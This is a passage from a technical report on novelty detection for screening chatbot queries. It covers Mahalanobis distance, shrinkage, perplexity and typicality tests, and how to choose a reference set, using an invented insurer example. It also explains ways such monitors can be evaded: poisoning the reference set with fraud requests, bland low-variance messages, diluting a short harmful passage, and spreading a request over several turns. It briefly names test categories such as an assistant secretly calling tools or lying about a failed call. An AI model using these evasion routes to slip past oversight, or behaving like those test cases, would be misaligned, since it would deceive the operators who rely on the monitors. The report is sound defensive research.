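where v is the average variance per coordinate, I the identity matrix and α a number between 0 and 1. Every direction now has a variance of at least αv. With α = 0.1, a deviation of squared length v in a direction without reference variation adds 10 to D², where the pseudoinverse would add nothing. At α = 1, the score is just Euclidean distance in different units. Talur and colleagues fixed α at 0.1 and also tried the Ledoit-Wolf method, which chooses α from the data to minimise the expected squared error of the covariance. The two gave almost the same results. With five examples of each kind of request, a fixed α of 0.1 had these effects:

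| Dataset | Reference examples | AUROC without shrinkage | AUROC with shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, 3 broad kinds | 15 | 0.714 | 0.949 |
| SNIPS, 5 kinds | 25 | 0.766 | 0.902 |
| ROSTD, 12 kinds | 60 | 0.851 | 0.944 |
| CLINC150, 150 kinds | 750 | 0.943 | 0.948 |

Talur and colleagues found no benefit from shrinkage with 1,500 examples from CLINC150. An operator with 10,000 queries and 1,024 coordinates probably doesn't need it, but a little shrinkage has almost no downside. In *TrajGuard*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) add a multiple of the identity matrix for numerical stability, even with 8,000 benign instructions.

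### Adding a new group of queries

Adding Swahili questions to the insurer's English reference set lowers the Gaussian score of new Swahili questions smoothly, without the sudden drop at the tenth addition. The following calculation is original to this report and assumes an idealised Gaussian.

Let n English questions have mean μ and covariance C, and let m Swahili questions with the same covariance join them. The vector δ runs from the English mean to the Swahili mean, and Δ² = δᵀC⁻¹δ is the squared Mahalanobis distance between them before the addition. Write π = m/(n + m) for the Swahili share of the enlarged set. The new mean and covariance are

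μ_new = μ + πδ

C_new = C + π(1 − π) δδᵀ

The mean moves slightly towards the Swahili questions, and the variance increases along the line that joins the two groups. The Sherman-Morrison formula gives the inverse of a matrix after such an addition:

(C + a δδᵀ)⁻¹ = C⁻¹ − a C⁻¹δδᵀC⁻¹ / (1 + aΔ²)

The Swahili centre now lies (1 − π)δ away from the mean. Setting a = π(1 − π) gives its new squared distance:

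D² = (1 − π)² Δ² / (1 + π(1 − π) Δ²)

As Δ² increases, this expression approaches (1 − π)/π, which equals n/m, and never exceeds it. With 10,000 English and 20 Swahili questions, the squared distance of the Swahili centre is at most 500, however far away it was before. If it started at 10,000, the formula gives:

| Swahili questions added (m) | Squared distance of the Swahili centre | Upper limit (n/m) |
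|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | none |
| 1 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 1,666 | 2,000 |
| 20 | 476 | 500 |
| 100 | 99 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 |

Whether 500 is low enough depends on the threshold. An actual Swahili question also varies in all the ways English questions do, so its D² is about d higher than the centre's. With d = 1,024 and m = 20, it scores about 1,500. In the ideal Gaussian, 99% of normal queries score below 1,132, so a detector with that threshold would still flag almost every Swahili question. With 100 examples instead of 20, it would flag about 40% of them, and with 1,000, under 2%.

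Real embeddings are less regular, which makes the threshold looser. Feng and colleagues report typical Mahalanobis distances of 50 to 100 in their models, or 2,500 to 10,000 squared. When scores vary by thousands, one can easily rise by 500 and stay within the normal range. The team fitted their Gaussian to a training set of at most 85,000 conversations, so adding 20 Swahili conversations would limit the squared distance of the Swahili centre to about 4,300 or less. That may be why 20 additions removed most of their false alarms on harmless Swahili conversations.

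A few examples in the reference set can therefore keep a large group of harmless queries from being flagged. The same algebra applies to harmful queries. If 20 fraud requests of one unusual kind get into the insurer's reference set, all at once or over several months, every later request of that kind gets the same reduction in its outlier score.

The limit depends on the new group's share of the reference set, not on its number of examples as with nearest neighbours. If the insurer expands the English part from 10,000 to 100,000 questions and keeps the same 20 Swahili ones, the limit rises from 500 to 5,000. Taking a larger random sample from a contaminated log does not reduce the contaminated share. If 0.2% of the log consists of one kind of fraud request, the limit is about 500 whether the insurer samples 10,000 queries or a million.

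The additions can also lower D² for queries that don't resemble them, because the extra variance applies in both directions along the line through the two centres. The D² of a query twice as far out as the Swahili centre falls from 40,000 to about 1,900, although the reference set contains nothing near it. A nearest-neighbour detector would still flag that query, so contamination harms a Gaussian detector on a wider range of queries.

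### Several languages or tasks in one reference set

Suppose now that half of the reference questions are English and half are Swahili. The mean lies midway between the two groups, where there may be no questions at all. By the formula above with π = 1/2, each group's centre has a D² of at most 1, while the midpoint has a D² of 0, the lowest possible score. A single Gaussian has only one peak, so it can cover two separate groups only by also covering the gap between them. The same happens with two tasks, such as questions about claims and requests for Python code.

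The usual remedy is to give each group its own mean and score a query by its distance to the nearest one:

D²(x) = the smallest value of (x − μ_g)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − μ_g) over all groups g

Here C is the covariance within each group, averaged over all groups. Talur and colleagues use one mean for each kind of request. *AdaptiveGuard* uses two, one for safe prompts and one for unsafe prompts. The squared distance between the English and Swahili centres is 10,000, so the midpoint now has a D² of 2,500 from each.

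Even small groups benefit from having their own mean. If the 20 Swahili questions have one alongside 10,000 English questions, a new Swahili question scores about 1,075. It would score about 1,024 if the mean were known exactly, and the other 51 comes from estimating the mean with only 20 examples. Nearly nine in ten new Swahili questions would pass the threshold of 1,132, compared with almost none under a single Gaussian. Fraud requests would pass just as easily if 20 of them had their own mean, but someone would first have to separate them as a group and would probably notice what they were.

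Groups may also differ in spread. Questions about opening hours are much alike, while questions about hospital bills vary widely. With a shared covariance, the detector is too lenient around the first group and too strict around the second. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (Linderman, Chen and Linderman, 2025) compared the covariances of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet and found that they differed by more than sampling error could explain. Some classes were more spread out than average in nearly every direction, and others were less spread out.

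A few hundred queries are far too few to estimate a separate covariance matrix for each group, since a matrix for 1,024 coordinates has 524,800 distinct entries. Linderman and colleagues therefore estimate all the covariances together and pull each towards the shared one. Depending on how strong a pull the data support, the result can range from one shared covariance to a separate estimate for each group. This is shrinkage again, with the other groups as the target. In their tests, the approach helped most when groups differed in covariance and had few examples each, although the version with full covariance matrices could still overfit. The tests used only images, so the benefit for user queries is still a guess.

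An operator who doesn't know the groups can fit a Gaussian mixture to try to find them. The mixture weights each group's Gaussian by the group's share of the reference set. A share of 20 in 10,020 would add only about 12 to the equivalent squared distance, compared with nearly 500 under a single Gaussian. This requires the fitting procedure to give those 20 questions their own component. With eight components for 10,000 questions, it may well merge them into a larger one.

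Ganguly and colleagues tested a mixture of eight Gaussians with a shared covariance on twelve collections of harmful text, and its AUROC was within 0.004 of a single Gaussian's on each. The single Gaussian's errors in those tests evidently didn't come from gaps between groups.

Dividing the reference set into more groups also has a drawback, because outliers then tend to lie closer to one of the centres. When Talur and colleagues went from 3 to 20 kinds of request, the distance from an outlier to the nearest centre fell by 20%. With all 150 kinds, the average distance between normal requests and outliers was 37% lower. A general-purpose assistant with hundreds of normal tasks has fewer gaps between its groups of normal requests than the insurer's chatbot, whichever scoring formula its operator chooses.

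### Perplexity

A language model assigns each token in a text a probability p_t, given the tokens before it. The perplexity of a text with T tokens is

perplexity = exp(−(log p_1 + … + log p_T) / T)

A perplexity of 8 means that predicting the text was, on average, as hard as picking one of eight equally likely tokens. Perplexity is low for text like the training data and high for unfamiliar text, so an operator can use it directly as a novelty score.

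For a likelihood score from a language model, the reference set is everything the model was trained on. Feng and colleagues took a pretrained model and trained it further to predict whole safe conversations. The operator chooses these conversations, but not the vast general collection used for pretraining. That collection probably includes plenty of Swahili, crime novels, chemistry textbooks and arguments on internet forums. A harmful request in ordinary English may therefore have low perplexity even if nothing like it appears in the operator's own data. Reliably removing a bad example means retraining the model without it, rather than deleting a row, as with nearest neighbours, or recalculating a mean.

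Averaging over tokens also dilutes a short anomaly, as mean pooling does with embeddings. Suppose a 500-token prompt consists of 480 ordinary tokens with an average loss (−log p) of 2.0 and a 20-token harmful passage with an average loss of 8.0. The overall average is 2.24, which gives a perplexity of 9.4, compared with 7.4 for an entirely ordinary prompt. A harmless prompt in a slightly unusual style, with a loss of 2.3 throughout, has a perplexity of 10.0. Any threshold low enough to catch the harmful prompt would also flag the harmless one. The operator could score short windows instead and keep the highest score, but then a single surname or policy number could trigger an alarm.

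Feng and colleagues saw this dilution when they added perplexity to a guard model based on Gemma 2 9B and kept false positives on normal conversations at 1%. Recall on extremely sycophantic answers rose from 49.9% to 58.6%, because the flattery is spread throughout the answer. Recall on conversations in which an assistant secretly used a tool fell from 2.8% to 0.1%. In one of their examples of tool-related failures, a user asks for a pizza and the assistant calls a mortgage calculator, but very few tokens in that exchange are surprising in themselves.

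Mahalanobis distance raised recall on the secret tool use to 8.5%, but only when Feng and colleagues computed it from the last token's vector. Recall was 1.3% when they used the average of all the token vectors. Across the seven kinds of failure missing from training, the guard model's average recall rose from 31.3% to 36.3% with perplexity, 38.1% with Mahalanobis distance, and 39.2% with both. These gains are modest, and the two scores catch many of the same failures.

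### Outliers with high likelihood

Perplexity and Mahalanobis distance both rely on outliers having low likelihood. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) starts from counterexamples in which image models gave outliers a higher likelihood than the kind of images they were trained on.

This can happen because in high dimension the most likely point is not a typical one. A Gaussian with 1,024 coordinates has its highest density at the mean, where D² = 0, but nearly all its samples have a D² between 900 and 1,150. They form a thin shell around an almost empty centre. Ganguly and colleagues checked this on 10,000 safe instructions and found that their distances from the mean closely followed the theoretical curve. Suppose a script sends the insurer thousands of bland messages that vary around the same mean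 as real questions but only half as much in every direction. Their average D² is a quarter of 1,024, or 256. A detector that flags only high scores would rate all of them as more normal than any real customer's question.

The same reversal also occurs with text. In Ganguly and colleagues' tests, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.22 on MaliciousInstruct, a collection of plainly worded harmful instructions, so the harmful instruction scored as more normal than the safe text in 78% of pairs. Across six collections of adversarial and harmful prompts, including MaliciousInstruct, the AUROC ranged from 0.22 to 0.54. One likely reason is that the safe reference texts were very mixed, so a short request in standard English was nearer the middle than many of the safe texts. Nearest-neighbour distance also had an AUROC of 0.22 on one of the six collections, so the Gaussian formula cannot be the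 only cause.

Nalisnick and colleagues' remedy is a typicality test, which flags likelihoods that are unusual in either direction:

|−log p(x) − H| > ε

where H is the average of −log p over normal data and ε is the tolerance. For a Gaussian, this amounts to flagging any query whose D² is too far above or below d. The test would catch the bland messages at 256. With perplexity, it would also catch a prompt that repeats one word 500 times, which a language model soon predicts almost perfectly.

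The test would help much less with MaliciousInstruct. If the scores of safe and harmful prompts both followed a bell curve with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.22 would put the average harmful prompt only about 1.1 standard deviations below the average safe one. That is well within the normal range, so a two-sided test with 1% false alarms would catch only about 7% of the harmful prompts. Nalisnick and colleagues designed the test for groups of inputs, where averaging reduces the spread of the scores. The standard deviation of D² falls from 45 for a single query to 9 for the mean of 25. Like T3's batch measures, the test is better suited to a burst of similar traffic than to a single query.

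### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh make a more basic objection in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (2021). Even someone who knew the exact density of normal data could not use it alone to decide what is an outlier, because density changes with the coordinates in which one describes the data. For a reversible change of coordinates y = f(x), the densities are related by

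p_Y(y) = p_X(x) / |det J(x)|

where J is the matrix of derivatives of f. The determinant measures how much f stretches the space around x, and stretching a region lowers its density.

The choice of scale can change which queries have low density, even with a single coordinate. Suppose the natural logarithm of query length follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 50 characters. A 200-character query has 1.4 times the density of a 10-character query when density is measured over log length. When it is measured over length itself, the 10-character query has 14 times the density of the 200-character one. A detector that flags low density would therefore flag the short query first on the log scale and the long query first on the length scale, although the queries and their probabilities are the same. Le Lan and Dinh show that a suitable change of coordinates can even give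 every normal point the same density, so that a density threshold cannot separate them.

Mahalanobis distance doesn't change if the operator rotates the embeddings or multiplies a coordinate by ten, because the covariance changes to match any linear change. Switching to a different encoder or hidden layer, or scaling embeddings to length 1, is a nonlinear change and can reorder the scores. Nonlinear changes also affect the typicality test, because they shift −log p by a different amount at each point. They don't affect scores that divide one density by another, because the same Jacobian determinant appears in both densities and cancels.

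Low density is a sensible warning sign when the encoder places similar meanings together, and the objection does not show that density scores fail in practice. It does mean that a bigger reference set cannot make up for a poor encoder, because even a perfect density estimate would not determine which coordinates to use.

The objection does not apply directly to perplexity, because texts are discrete. Each text has a probability, not a density, and relabelling the texts does not change it. But perplexity divides the total loss by the number of tokens, T, which creates a similar problem. A sentence with a total loss of 40 has a perplexity of 55 if the tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens) produces 10 tokens, and 7.4 if it produces 20. Tokenisers often split Swahili into more pieces than English, so two equally probable sentences in the two languages can receive very different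 scores.

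## Which queries to count as normal

All of these scores measure how unusual a query is relative to the reference set, so the operator has to decide whose queries to put in it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance*, treat this choice as a setting of the measurement itself. Their subject is how to test language models for creativity, and they point out that "novel" means something different relative to a training corpus, a collection of human writing or a model's own output. The operator of a chatbot has five main populations to choose from:

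| Reference population | What a flag means | Typical misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's training data | The developers did not prepare the model for this query | Misuse and off-topic requests that resemble the training data | Operators rarely have the data |
| A curated instruction set | The query is unlike a clean sample of requests to assistants in general | Common requests that are off-topic for this product | False alarms on real queries |
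| The product's documents or stated purpose | The product may have nothing to answer the query with | Harmful requests on the product's own subject | Someone has to write or collect example queries |
| Recent live traffic | Customers have not lately asked anything similar | Misuse that is already common | Screening, and storing private text |
| One customer's history | This customer does not usually ask this | A customer who misused the service from the start | Little data per customer |

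### The model's training data

If the reference set is the model's training data, a flagged query is one on which the model's safety training may fail. Developers often don't release the instruction-tuning data that teaches a model to follow requests (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024, *WildChat*), so few operators can build such a detector.

Feng and colleagues faced the same problem with the MOOD benchmark. Models on the market have already trained on large safety datasets, so an outsider cannot tell which failures would be new to them. The team therefore trained its own monitors on a restricted population of 533,620 general instruction-following examples and 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. They took the prompts for the labelled conversations from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of paired assistant responses. One language model wrote new answers with a set level of harmful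 intent, and another scored how harmful the results were.

They also checked that the training conversations lacked the features that were supposed to be new in the tests, such as an assistant lying about a failed software call. A language model searched a sample of the conversations for these features. It usually flagged under 1% of the sample, and most of those flags were mistakes. An operator can use the same check on any reference set, for example to find out whether it contains requests for medical diagnoses.

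Some pretraining corpora are public, and an operator can measure novelty against one of these without training a model. Wang and colleagues use the Pile, a large text corpus, and define

novelty(t) = the share of 4-grams in text t that do not occur in the Pile

where a 4-gram is a run of four consecutive words or tokens. For prompts in a creative-writing benchmark, the average was about 0.6 to 0.7, well above that for ordinary instructions. An inventive story prompt would thus probably look more suspicious than a plainly worded request for help with a crime. This is a poor fit for a general assistant. When Zhao and colleagues classified 1,000 English conversations with ChatGPT, 61.9% opened with a request for help with writing.

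### Curated instruction sets and real queries

Curated sets are free, public and mostly clean. Ganguly and colleagues built T3's reference set of about 40,000 examples from such sets, including Alpaca (prompts written by a language model), Dolly (prompts written by experts) and OpenAssistant (prompts written by volunteers).

WildChat, a public log of about a million conversations, shows how far such sets are from what people type. Zhao and colleagues collected it between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering free access to ChatGPT to anyone who agreed to share their chats. They compared it with the three curated sets and with LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public log of real conversations:

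| | Alpaca | Dolly | OpenAssistant | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average user prompt, in tokens | 20 | 110 | 33 | 70 | 296 |
| Turns per conversation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.34 | 2.02 | 2.54 |
| Languages | 1 | 1 | 11 | 65 | 68 |
| User turns flagged as toxic | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.53% | 3.08% | 6.05% |

Prompt length in Alpaca has a standard deviation of 15 tokens, so the average WildChat prompt is 18 standard deviations longer than the average Alpaca prompt. If length affects the embedding at all, a detector that uses Alpaca as its reference set is likely to flag many prompts that contain a pasted letter or essay.

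Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned a copy of Llama-2 7B, a small open language model, on each dataset and measured how well it predicted the opening prompts in the others. The WildChat copy predicted OpenAssistant's prompts better than any copy except the one trained on OpenAssistant, and it came close to the best on Alpaca and Dolly. In a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, WildChat covered nearly all the area that the other datasets covered, as well as areas they didn't. The curated prompts therefore resemble some of what real people ask but leave out much of the rest. WildChat is now more than two years old, and people who chat anonymously on a free research site are not typical customers, so the exact mix of queries will differ elsewhere.

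The label on a curated set can also be misleading. In Ganguly and colleagues' test on HH-RLHF, where every detector scored about 0.5, a response counted as "safe" if human raters had preferred it to another. Raters had to choose one even when both were toxic, so some toxic text was labeled safe. Ganguly and colleagues blame this text for the low scores, but the design of the test probably contributed too. Each rejected response answers the same prompt as a preferred one and may differ from it by a single word, so the two would have been close together even if the reference set had contained no toxic text.

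HH-RLHF also appears in T3's own reference set. The main text lists only Alpaca, Dolly and OpenAssistant as sources and describes the set as free of harmful content, but the appendix lists HH-RLHF as a fourth source with an equal share, about 10,000 examples. Feng and colleagues used the same dataset more carefully, taking only its prompts and having a model score each new conversation for harm.

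Some published results depend on an easily overlooked change of reference set. OR-Bench includes harmless prompts that models tend to refuse by mistake. At 95% recall on the benchmark's toxic prompts, T3 flagged 22% of the harmless ones, which Ganguly and colleagues present as a good balance between safety and usefulness. For this test, however, they replaced the general reference set with 3,500 of OR-Bench's own harmless prompts. T3 can therefore learn to pass borderline queries if the operator supplies thousands of them, but an operator with only Alpaca and Dolly should expect more false alarms.

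### Normal framing instead of normal topics

A curated set can also represent normal ways of asking, whatever the subject. *Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) separates a prompt's goal (how to cheat in an online exam) from its framing (a scene in a film script). Its detector, FrameShield, uses a reference set of about 1,200 benign prompts to detect unusual framing.

FrameShield first needs a small network that splits a language model's activations into two vectors, one for the goal and one for the framing. Farzam and colleagues train it on pairs of prompts that share either a goal or a framing, but not both. Prompts with the same framing and different goals should get similar framing vectors, and the two vectors together must contain enough information to reconstruct the original activations.

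The detector then finds the directions in which the benign framing vectors vary and rescales each to a variance of 1. It ignores the first r directions, which account for 80% of the original variance, and scores a new prompt by

s = the sum of z_i² over the remaining directions i > r

where z_i is the prompt's rescaled deviation from the benign mean in direction i. A prompt thus gets a high score for departing from the benign set in ways that benign framings hardly ever do. The threshold is the 95th percentile for benign prompts.

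FrameShield, using the final layer, was 82% accurate on Llama3-8B, compared with 75% for JBShield, an earlier detector that also uses activations. On Llama2-7B, FrameShield was 58% accurate, compared with 73% for JBShield. A second version of FrameShield was more accurate than JBShield on every model, but it used harmful prompts to choose the layer. The separation of goal and framing is also incomplete. In Llama3-8B, a prompt's framing explains 22% of the variance in the framing vectors, and its goal explains 18%.

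The reference prompts are a bigger obstacle for an operator. GPT-4.1 rewrote many of them, so the detector learns how GPT-4.1 phrases harmless requests rather than how customers do. An insurer could use its own customers' questions instead. Few of those are framed as film scripts, so a request framed that way would stand out. The same framing would be normal at a general assistant, where most conversations may begin with a request for help with writing. The insurer's fraud question would pass in either case because it has no special framing.

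### The product's documents and purpose

An operator with a narrow product can start by counting queries that fit the product's purpose as normal. Nearly every detection method Ganguly and colleagues tried did extremely well when the reference set was mathematics problems and the outliers were questions about philosophy, literature or cooking.

The oldest way to define an assistant's purpose is to list the kinds of request it supports. CLINC150, the 2019 dataset by Larson and colleagues, lists 150 in ten domains. Researchers still use it to test detectors, as in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026). Its standard test split has 4,500 supported queries and 1,000 unsupported ones, although *Agentic Clustering* (2026) notes that some studies drop the unsupported ones. The domains can also stand for separate services. *Discriminative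 Nearest Neighbor Few-Shot Intent Detection by Transferring Natural Language Inference* (2020) ran one test on all ten domains together and others on banking, credit cards, work or travel alone. A request to set an alarm is normal for an assistant that covers all ten domains but out of scope for one that covers only banking.

A list like this suits a product that does a fixed set of things. Many newer chatbots instead answer from a knowledge base, a collection of documents from which the system retrieves passages for the language model to use. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Triantafyllopoulos, Qu and colleagues (2025) screen queries to such systems by testing whether the documents can support an answer. They treat whether the operator's policy allows an answer as a separate question, which they don't test. The fraud question would pass their test because the insurer's documents cover claims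 at length, even though the policy doesn't allow an answer.

The method first embeds each document and finds up to 200 directions in which the embeddings vary most. It then keeps a smaller number of these, either those with the most variance or those that best separate in-domain from out-of-domain queries, and describes each query by its position along them. One detector draws a ball around the new query and takes a majority vote among the labelled training queries inside it. If the ball is empty, the detector flags the query.

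The documents therefore only define the coordinates, and the reference points are labelled queries. Using queries makes sense because a passage from a policy document does not read like a customer's question about it. But an operator with documents but no queries yet would have to write questions for each document or have a language model write them. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues warn that generated queries may make the two classes too easy to separate.

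The tests used four datasets covering 16 domains, with queries from the other domains as outliers. The best detector on each dataset was between 94.5% and 99.0% accurate. Mahalanobis distance did best on questions about COVID-19 (99.0%) but reached only 80.0% on substance use, where nearest-neighbour distance reached 97.6%. A badly estimated covariance may explain the low score, since the substance-use data has 629 question-answer pairs and the embeddings have 768 coordinates.

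Real attacks were much harder to detect. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues hand-labelled 201 of the queries that users of the forum 4chan had sent in an attack on the COVID-19 chatbot, and no detector had an accuracy above 77.1% on them. Three quite different detectors had an accuracy of exactly 76.6%, probably because they flagged almost every query and about 76.6% of the queries were out of domain.

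In a further test with 150 rephrased COVID-19 questions and 150 queries from the 4chan attack, their detector caught 48 of the attack queries and wrongly flagged 16 of the COVID-19 questions. GPT-4o caught 89 and wrongly flagged 24, but it took about three seconds per query, while the detector took 26 millionths of a second. The detector may have been right to let through some of the 102 attack queries it missed. The team had already found that the documents could answer some of the 4chan queries, and the chatbot gave more relevant answers to the missed queries than to the caught ones.

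### Recent live traffic

Logs contain the long messages, odd topics and languages that curated sets lack, but they also contain misuse. Zhao and colleagues ran two toxicity classifiers over the user turns in WildChat. One flagged 8.12% of turns and the other 6.05%. Together they flagged 10.46%, but they agreed on only 3.73%. The team read examples that only one classifier had flagged and found that most were toxic. An operator who removes only the turns that both classifiers flag would therefore leave most of the toxic text in the reference set.

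Jailbreaks in a log are often copies of prompts that circulate online. The most frequent one in WildChat was sent 3,903 times by 211 users. A random sample of 10,000 of the log's 2.6 million turns would contain about 15 copies, enough for a nearest-neighbour detector with k = 10 to treat that jailbreak as normal. Removing duplicates before sampling leaves only one copy. Deduplication therefore removes much of this misuse, as well as protecting against a monitoring script, but it misses versions that users have reworded.

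*Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) screens its data more heavily. It takes the 478,498 English conversations in WildChat, removes those that the chatbot refused at once or that were labelled adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable, and randomly samples 100,000 of the rest. This suits a study of how ordinary conversations go wrong. But a detector that used the sample as its reference set would flag non-English and vague queries as well as jailbreaks, because the screening removed all three.

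Another service's log is a poor substitute for an operator's own. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for browsing chat logs, finds a cluster of requests to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney in WildChat and a cluster of chemistry questions in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Both logs come from general-purpose chatbots, so the queries an insurer receives will differ from either log much more than the two logs differ from each other.

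Operators may also not be allowed to keep what their customers write. WildChat users had to accept a data agreement and then confirm it before they could use the service. Zhao and colleagues removed names, phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers from the text and replaced internet addresses with hashes (codes that hide the original address). They acknowledge that researchers could still link conversations by the same person. If an operator replaces names with placeholders in the reference set, it should do the same to each new query before computing the embedding. Otherwise the detector may treat a query as novel because it contains an ordinary surname.

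### The history of one customer

A separate reference set for each customer could reveal a change that a shared one hides. If an account that has only asked about glasses asks how to change the bank details for refunds, someone may have stolen the account. A shared set would treat the question as normal because thousands of other customers ask it.

Most users' histories are too short to serve as their own reference distribution. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) follows chatbot users over time in a later edition of WildChat, linking conversations by hashed internet address. After removing 3,099 addresses that accounted for 677,000 conversations, it has 2,522,330 conversations from 1,830,631 addresses, about 1.4 each. It treats its findings about individual WildChat users with caution because an address identifies a person poorly. Logged-in customers are easier to follow, but with k = 10 a detector still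 needs at least ten earlier queries from a customer before it can compute a score.

Individual histories also make persistent misuse look normal. A customer who has asked about false claims every week for a year has a reference set full of such questions. Individual histories make more sense for business customers that send thousands of queries a day, and as an addition to a shared reference set.

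### A single query or a whole conversation

The operator also has to decide what counts as one item in the reference set. In WildChat, about 59% of conversations have a single turn, but these conversations account for only about 23% of all turns. First turns make up 39% of all turns, and the other 61% are follow-ups such as "And for my daughter?" A reference set of opening prompts, such as Alpaca or Dolly, contains nothing like these follow-ups.

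A follow-up query can give a detector almost no information on its own. A user can also spread a harmful request over several turns, each of them ordinary. Scoring the whole conversation addresses both problems. Feng and colleagues do this because several of the failures in MOOD are in the assistant's answers. But conversations grow with each turn, so the reference set must contain both unfinished and complete ones. If it contains only complete ones, the detector may flag opening questions for being short. A single harmful turn also affects the score less in a long conversation, just as a short passage does in a long prompt.

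A reasonable compromise is to embed each message together with the two or three before it, both in the reference set and in live use. If the operator samples messages at random, a 30-turn conversation contributes, on average, 30 times as many messages as a one-turn conversation. Taking at most a few messages from each conversation prevents a handful of talkative users from dominating the reference set.

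### Building a reference set for the insurer

Suppose the insurer's chatbot has been running for nine weeks. The insurer uses the first eight for the reference set and the ninth for calibration. All numbers in this example are invented.

1. State the permitted uses. The chatbot may answer questions about cover, claims and bills, in any language. It may not write code or help with homework, even though customers ask it to.
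2. Clean the log. The eight weeks contain 300,000 messages. Of these, 81,000 are copies of the test message that a monitoring script sends every minute, 13,000 are near copies of other customers' questions and 6,000 are outside the permitted uses. That leaves 200,000.
3. Divide the messages into groups by language, task and length. If one employer's benefits office sent a large share of them, it would form a group too.
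4. Draw 10,000 messages, with a minimum number from each group.
5. Screen the sample for misuse. Two guard models read it, and staff check the 300 messages that either one flags. They put 220 back, including "Does my plan cover treatment for heroin addiction?", and replace the other 80 with new ones from the same groups. They also read the small clusters, because guard models are likely to miss fraud questions in polite English.
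6. Draw 4,000 messages at random from the ninth week as the calibration set. Staff remove the script's messages, out-of-scope requests and misuse, but keep repeated questions from customers, because these will also recur in live use.

Dividing by language alone may not be enough. *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (2024) classified the uses of ChatGPT in WildChat and found that the main use was searching for information in Dutch, Portuguese and Russian, and a category it calls "support" in German, English and Japanese. If the insurer's Spanish speakers mostly ask about bills, its few Spanish questions about surgery need to be considered separately.

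The fourth step requires a decision about weights. The insurer could sample in proportion to traffic or take the same number from each group. In this example it takes 500 from each and divides the other 7,500 places in proportion:

| Group | Messages after cleaning | Proportional | Equal | Minimum of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, cover | 96,000 | 4,800 | 2,000 | 4,100 |
| English, claims and bills | 80,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 3,500 |
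| English, pasted letters | 16,000 | 800 | 2,000 | 1,100 |
| Spanish | 7,000 | 350 | 2,000 | 762 |
| Swahili | 1,000 | 50 | 1,000 (all) | 538 |

Suppose one Swahili question in ten is about hospital bills. A proportional sample contains about five of these. A nearest-neighbour detector with k = 10 needs ten, and the sample has only about a 2% chance of containing that many. A sample with the minimum contains about 54. For a Gaussian detector, the minimum lowers the limit on the squared distance of the Swahili centre from 199 to about 18. The English groups lose little, because nearest-neighbour distances hardly depend on whether a topic has 4,100 or 4,800 examples. Equal weights would help the small groups further but would use up every Swahili message in the log.

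Sampling small groups more heavily also increases contamination. If the 1,000 Swahili messages include 20 fraud requests of one kind, a proportional sample contains about one of them, while the sample with a minimum contains about 11, so such requests count as normal. Staff should therefore check the small groups most closely, and 538 messages are few enough to read in full.

The calibration set should contain each group of queries in proportion to its share of traffic, because the false positive rate is a share of the queries that arrive. Suppose the detector flags 0.5% of harmless messages in each English group and 5% in Spanish and Swahili. A calibration set with equal groups would give a false positive rate of 2.3%, but the rate in live traffic would be 0.68%. That overall rate still doesn't show the 5% rate in Spanish and Swahili, which is a reason to consider separate thresholds.

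### The wrong-question objection

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that careful choices like these cannot fix most OOD detectors. They mainly criticize detectors built on a classifier trained to sort normal inputs into known classes. Such a detector measures either how far an input's features (the classifier's internal vector for it) are from those of the training data, or how unsure the classifier is about the input's class. Neither measurement determines whether the input comes from a different distribution.

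Li and colleagues support this with experiments on images. They trained a small network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then used pictures of dogs as outliers. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network had not been trained to tell dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped. For larger networks, they trained a simple classifier on the features of both normal images and outliers, which no real detector could do. Even this classifier could not fully separate the harder sets, because the features lacked some of the differences that any distance formula would need.

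Other differences are present in the features but hard to find among many irrelevant ones. When Li and colleagues used the outliers to choose the most useful directions, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped detect one kind of outlier made other kinds harder to detect.

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues' results fit this pattern. When they chose the directions that best separated known in-domain queries from known out-of-domain ones, instead of choosing by variance, the ball detector's accuracy rose from 72.9% to 87.0% on generated attacks about substance use but fell from 89.6% to 87.6% on general web queries. Choosing directions this way requires out-of-domain examples, which an operator doesn't have for a kind of misuse that hasn't appeared yet.

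The point about features applies less strongly to the insurer, because its general text encoder has learned from far more varied material than three classes of image. Large blind spots are therefore less likely, but the encoder may still not separate honest claims from dishonest ones. Switching to a model of the data's density would not avoid the objection, since Li and colleagues argue that density and generative models have fundamental limitations of their own.

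An operator who only wants to send unusual queries to a reviewer does not need to know which distribution they came from. Li and colleagues distinguish OOD detection from anomaly detection, which looks for inputs that differ markedly from the rest, including rare ones from the normal population. A Swahili question may be a rare but genuine part of the insurer's traffic. Sending it to a reviewer is still sensible if nobody has checked how the chatbot answers in Swahili, and a mistake takes up a few minutes of the reviewer's time. The operator would need a stronger claim about what the flag means to justify refusing to answer.

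This reply justifies only the action taken on flagged queries. When a harmful query has the same features as a normal one, the novelty detector passes it and no reviewer sees it. The insurer therefore cannot treat the absence of a flag as a sign that a query is safe, and still needs a guard model to check the queries the detector passes.

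## Telling unfamiliar queries from harmful ones

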